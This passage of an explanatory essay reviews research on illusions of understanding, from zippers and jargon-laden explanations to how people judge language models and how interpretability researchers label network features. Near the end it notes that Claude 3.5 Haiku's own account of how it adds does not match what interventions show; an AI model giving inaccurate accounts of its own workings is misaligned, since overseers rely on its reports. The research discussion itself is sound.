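Participants rated their understanding lower after writing the explanations than before. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) reports that adults overestimate their knowledge of mechanisms but judge their knowledge of film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, and facts such as national capitals much more accurately, so general overconfidence doesn't explain the result.

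Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, attributes the illusion to properties that explanatory understanding has and other knowledge lacks. One is probably that it is harder to check. People can find out whether they know the capital of Peru by trying to name it, but to find out whether they can explain a lock, they have to produce the explanation, and few do that before rating their understanding.

Rozenblit and Keil also suspected that people notice a device's visible parts and overlook the hidden ones, or mistake knowing what a device does for knowing how it does it. Someone who lifts the lid of a cistern sees the float rise and the water stop. They may feel they have seen the whole mechanism, but the washer that stops the water is hidden inside the valve.

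*The Role of Prior Knowledge in Operating Equipment from Written Instructions* (Kieras, 1985) is consistent with this. Students who described everyday electronic devices from memory agreed on what the devices were for, what they looked like and how to operate them. Their accounts of the insides were sketchy and inconsistent, more so for a television than for simpler devices. People with years of experience in electronics also said little about how the devices worked inside, though Kieras thought the interviews may have discouraged them from saying more.

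Some of the overestimate may come from how participants interpret the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that a person trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. If participants first rate how well they can use a zipper and later how well they can explain it, their second rating will be lower even if both are accurate.

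### Explaining one thing and doubting another

The usual account of these experiments is that people notice the gaps in their knowledge of a device when they try to explain it. If so, failing to explain a zipper should not affect how well people think they understand a can opener. To test this, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (*Broad effects of shallow understanding*, 2023) asked 240 people to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one of them, and then rate all six again.

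Ratings fell for the device that people had explained, but also for the other five. People may give lower ratings whenever they answer the same kind of question a second time, so in two further experiments Meyers and colleagues added a group who copied out a text instead of explaining anything. Explaining still lowered people's ratings of things they hadn't explained, even unrelated ones. For example, people who had tried to explain a zipper reported knowing less about how snow forms.

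So a lower rating is only an indirect measure of the gaps a person has found, since it may partly reflect a general loss of confidence. That loss could also make people doubt things they do understand, but it can be useful. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, people who had tried to explain an unrelated topic, such as how a helicopter flies, were then more willing to revise their opinions on economic questions towards those of economists than towards those of the general public.

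People may also think they know something when they could only look it up. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that this illusion will grow as search engines and AI systems make answers easier to get, partly because people may think a shallow answer is deep when it comes from a source they trust.

### Charged leptons in a crushed sweet

*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments, with 6,698 participants, on how technical terms affect readers. One topic was why some sweets give off light when crushed. A circular explanation said only that crushing the sweet can produce visible light. A second version added "electromagnetic waves" and colliding "charged leptons", and a third replaced some of the plain words with these terms.

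Other participants read minimal explanations, or complete ones that described every step from cause to effect. The table shows how much jargon changed the average ratings compared with the plain version:

| Explanation | How jargon came in | Satisfaction | Comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | added | +0.68 | −0.10 |
| Circular | replaced plain words | +0.40 | −0.48 |
| Minimal | added | −0.02 | −0.60 |
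| Minimal | replaced plain words | −0.31 | −0.94 |
| Complete | added | −0.08 | −0.55 |
| Complete | replaced plain words | −0.39 | −0.83 |

(Differences of 0.10 or less could be chance.)

Jargon made an explanation more satisfying only when the plain version explained almost nothing. Readers were more satisfied with a circular explanation when jargon replaced its plain words, even though they found that version harder to understand.

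Cruz and Lombrozo think readers notice the gap in a circular explanation when it is written plainly, but assume an unfamiliar term fills that gap. In a later experiment, readers did report fewer gaps in circular explanations that contained jargon. Made-up terms such as "dryholysis" also worked, so readers weren't learning anything from the words. Jargon also made complete explanations seem to come from a more expert author, but it didn't make them more satisfying, so readers weren't just deferring to apparent expertise.

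The effect shrank when readers had to answer a follow-up question or write their own explanation. In the last experiment, people who had read jargon but left it out of their own explanations were especially likely to misjudge how good others would find those explanations.

Explanations of machines can fail in the same way. A reader who doesn't know what attention heads do learns little more from "A chatbot answers by means of its attention mechanism" than that the chatbot answers. The students who explained MagicApp's tricks by citing sensors gave the same kind of pseudo-explanation, but in everyday words.

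### The phaser bank

An explanation by parts can give people more than satisfaction. Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, taught 40 people to make a light flash on a control panel with a switch, a selector, two buttons and several lights. Before learning the procedures, half were told that the panel controlled the phasers, or beam weapons, of the Starship Enterprise. They learned that power flowed through a booster to two accumulators, and that the selector connected one of these to the phasers. The other half learned only the procedures, two for normal operation and eight for faults.

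| | Learned what was inside | Learned by rote |
|---|---|---|
| Time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct in later tests | 80% | 67% |
| Took a shortcut when one existed, after a week | 48% | 16% |

Learning about the inside took 19 minutes on average and saved less than 13 minutes of training on the ten procedures, so it would be worth the time only for somebody who went on using the panel or had to deal with new faults.

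Knowing about the inside of the device also led to some mistakes. People who had learned about it were about three times as likely to give up without pressing the firing button, having wrongly decided that the device couldn't work. In one situation, a light showed that the main accumulator was working, so the fault had to lie in the phasers and switching accumulators was pointless. About 80% of the people who had learned about the inside still tried the other accumulator, even though they had the facts they needed to find the fault.

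In a second experiment, ten people had to discover the procedures on their own. Those who had studied the diagram needed an average of 7.4 actions to find a first procedure that takes at least seven. Four of the five who hadn't studied it started with a procedure that takes five actions, and they needed an average of 26 to find it. After three rounds of practice with the faults, the group that hadn't studied the diagram needed no more actions than the other group. Trial and error had taught them what to do in these situations, but the experiment didn't test whether they could handle a fault they hadn't seen before.

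Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, then separated the facts about the inside to see which of them had helped. Some people learned which control affected which part and how the parts were connected. Others learned about the physics of phasers, with dilithium crystals, a reaction between matter and antimatter, and rings of energy in a doughnut-shaped vessel. The table shows how many actions people tried, on average, in each situation:

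| | Without the Star Trek story | With the Star Trek story |
|---|---|---|
| Not told how the controls and parts were connected | 24.3 | 17.7 |
| Told how they were connected | 6.3 | 6.3 |

The group in the upper right had studied a text about as long as the others' and passed a test on it. If they did better than people who had learned nothing about the inside, the difference was too small to rule out chance with only five people in each of these groups. The group in the lower left did as well as any other, although they had read about parts with uninformative names such as "buffer" and "pulser" and had learned nothing about why the parts were there.

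The physics text resembles the jargon about crushed sweets. It describes many causes, but none that connects to a switch. Kieras and Bovair had predicted that an explanation's depth would matter much less than whether people can use it to work out what to do. By that standard, knowing that a chatbot runs on a transformer with 96 layers helps a user very little. An attribution graph contains the right kind of facts because it shows connections, but only for one prompt at a time.

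### Three videos about language models

Most people learn about language models from short descriptions. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared three such descriptions in an experiment with 470 Americans who had no special knowledge of AI. Participants watched one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. One video presented language models as machines and described how they generate text, another as tools for certain tasks, and the third as companions. The researchers based the three on Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances.

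Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired. The average rating was 2.76 in the group that watched the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups. The companion video raised ratings of intellectual and emotional capacities but not bodily ones. The machine and tool videos did not reliably change the ratings.

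People who watched any of the videos were more confident in their ratings than people who watched none (4.95 versus 4.47). All three videos made people more confident that they knew what a language model is, even though the videos disagreed about it. The machine and tool videos also made people more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted, although these videos only described language models.

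To see whether the videos changed what people did, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment nine months later with 604 new participants. Each answered eight two-choice factual questions, such as whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. They could read a reply from a fictitious language model called Theta. Half of Theta's replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, for instance by saying that diving there was possible and then that the authorities had banned it.

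The videos had no clear effect on how often people agreed with Theta overall, which was about 75% of the time in every group. But people who had seen the machine video were more careful with self-contradictory replies. They agreed with 87% of the consistent replies and 57% of the self-contradictory ones, compared with 62% of the self-contradictory ones for all participants.

This is modest evidence that thinking of a language model as a machine helps people notice when something is wrong. It helped only with faults they could find by reading the reply closely. Nobody was good at spotting false replies, and participants agreed with them somewhat more often (80%) than with true ones (71%), perhaps because the questions were chosen to be hard and some had misleading answers. Theta was far less reliable than most real chatbots, and nobody knows how long the effect of one short video lasts.

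The second experiment again found that the machine video didn't lower people's estimates of a language model's mental capacities. Viewers could read the model's replies more critically without deciding that it has no thoughts.

### Why a judge seems clearer than an algorithm

When people think of a language model as a companion, they explain it by comparing it with other people, whom they believe they already understand. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) tested how well founded that belief is. It begins with Eric Loomis, an American sentenced to six years in 2013, partly because an algorithm rated him as likely to reoffend. He appealed, arguing that nobody outside the company that made the algorithm could tell how it had reached its result. But judges often don't explain how they assess defendants either, and people seem to mind this less.

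Bonezzi and colleagues asked people how well they understood the way a judge assesses the risk of reoffending, a recruiter assesses video interviews, or a radiologist finds a disease in a scan. Other people answered the same question about an algorithm that does the job. Half of the participants in each group had to explain the process in detail before giving their rating, from 1 to 7:

| Who or what decides | Rated without explaining first | Rated after explaining | Difference |
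|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 | 2.13 |
| Algorithm for the same task | 3.96 | 3.03 | 0.93 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 | 2.18 |
| Algorithm for the same task | 4.15 | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 | 1.75 |
| Algorithm for the same task | 3.17 | 2.61 | 0.56 |

People felt that they understood the humans much better than the algorithms, but most of that difference disappeared once they had tried to explain how the humans did the task. This result holds even though their ratings of how well they understood the algorithms started lower and so had less room to fall.

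The researchers think that people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another person does the same. They tested this in two ways:

- They told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge who will reoffend, and others that it is very difficult. This changed how much people overestimated their understanding of a judge. Their ratings fell by 1.38 after explaining if they thought the task was easy, and by 0.48 if they thought it was hard. It had no significant effect on the drop for an algorithm.
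- They asked some participants to write about what made them different from a radiologist. The drop for the radiologist shrank from 1.06 to 0.36. Writing about their differences from an algorithm had no significant effect on the drop for the algorithm.

In the first of these tests, people in all four groups rated their understanding of the decision between 3.1 and 3.3 on average after trying to explain it. Almost all the difference between the groups was in how well people thought they understood the decision beforehand.

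This suggests a particular danger in comparing a machine with a person. In the experiments on electricity, people carried over their mistakes about water tanks. People who compare a chatbot to a doctor may carry over a vague feeling of knowing how doctors think, which they would lose if they tried to explain it. They may also project more of their own thinking onto a chatbot than people did onto the algorithms in Bonezzi and colleagues' experiments, because those algorithms didn't hold conversations.

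### Labels that look right

Researchers who label the parts of a network have training and data that the people in these experiments lacked, but they can make a similar mistake. A common way to label a neuron is to collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what they share. The small network that stored Hebrew, DNA and recipes as three directions in a plane can show what may go wrong. Suppose that a neuron multiplies the stored vector by (0.5, 0.87), adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero:

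| Present in the text | Calculation | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.87 | 0.5 |
| DNA | −0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87 | 0.5 |
| recipe | −0.5 × 0.5 − 0.87 × 0.87 = −1 | 0 |

A neuron may activate on both Hebrew text and DNA sequences. A researcher who searches a collection of novels and newspapers will see it activate only on Hebrew and call it a Hebrew neuron, while one who searches a biology database will call it a DNA neuron. Each label fits everything that researcher has seen but fails on the other collection.

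*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), the study of the neuron whose pattern vanished in a different dataset, called this kind of mistake an "interpretability illusion." More data from the same source would not have exposed the mistake, because the texts that contradicted the neuron's label were in a different dataset.

Ameisen and colleagues plotted how one of Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition features responded to every sum of two numbers below 100, and found that its label was wrong. The same check isn't possible for a feature thought to represent dishonesty, because nobody can list every possible input. Even a label that predicts where a feature is active may not reflect anything the network learned, since such labels often worked about as well for networks with random weights.

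The jargon experiments also suggest that if someone labels a feature "deception" and a graph connects it to a false answer, readers may feel that the graph explains why the model lied. If researchers have checked only that the feature is active on stories about liars, the label may be filling a gap in the explanation, as "charged leptons" did. Cruz and Lombrozo tested only lay people, so how prone researchers are to this is an open question.

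*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* argues that scientists may also overestimate how deeply they understand things. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) describes lay people's explanations as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and notes recent views that scientists may not be so different.

In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) objects to calling every incomplete explanation an illusion, because all scientific explanations are incomplete and scientists who treat theirs as provisional aren't deceiving themselves. To expose the illusions that do occur, he recommends preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, and formal modelling, in which they state an explanation as equations or a program.

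Both make a scientist spell out the explanation, as Rozenblit and Keil asked their participants to do. Kieras did this with the control panel by writing a program that held the diagram of connections and some general rules about the flow of power. The program could work out how to operate the device. It also predicted at which steps people would pause longest, and their recorded times supported the predictions. A gap that a reader might not notice in a written explanation would have stopped the program from finding a procedure.

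Researchers could preregister an explanation of a network feature by writing down, before running the tests, which new inputs should activate the feature and how suppressing it should change the output.

### Asking for a prediction

If the sense of understanding is unreliable, people need another way to tell whether they understand. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* measures understanding by whether people can answer what-if questions about the thing explained and control it. This standard can serve as a test if the questions go beyond the cases given in the explanation.

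Kieras's experiment applied this test without asking participants how they felt. Those who had studied the physics of phasers could answer questions about their text, but they still had to try one control after another. Those who had learned how the parts were connected could work out what to do. Presumably they could also have answered questions they weren't asked. For example, they could have worked out that the main accumulator would still fire the phasers if the link between the booster and the second accumulator broke.

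Gao and colleagues passed a version of this test when they used their circuit for closing brackets to predict the model's mistakes in long lists.

Interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition features showed that its own account of how it adds, by carrying the 1, fails the test. Most readers will still find that account more satisfying than the researchers' graph, because it has no gaps and describes the method they learned at school.
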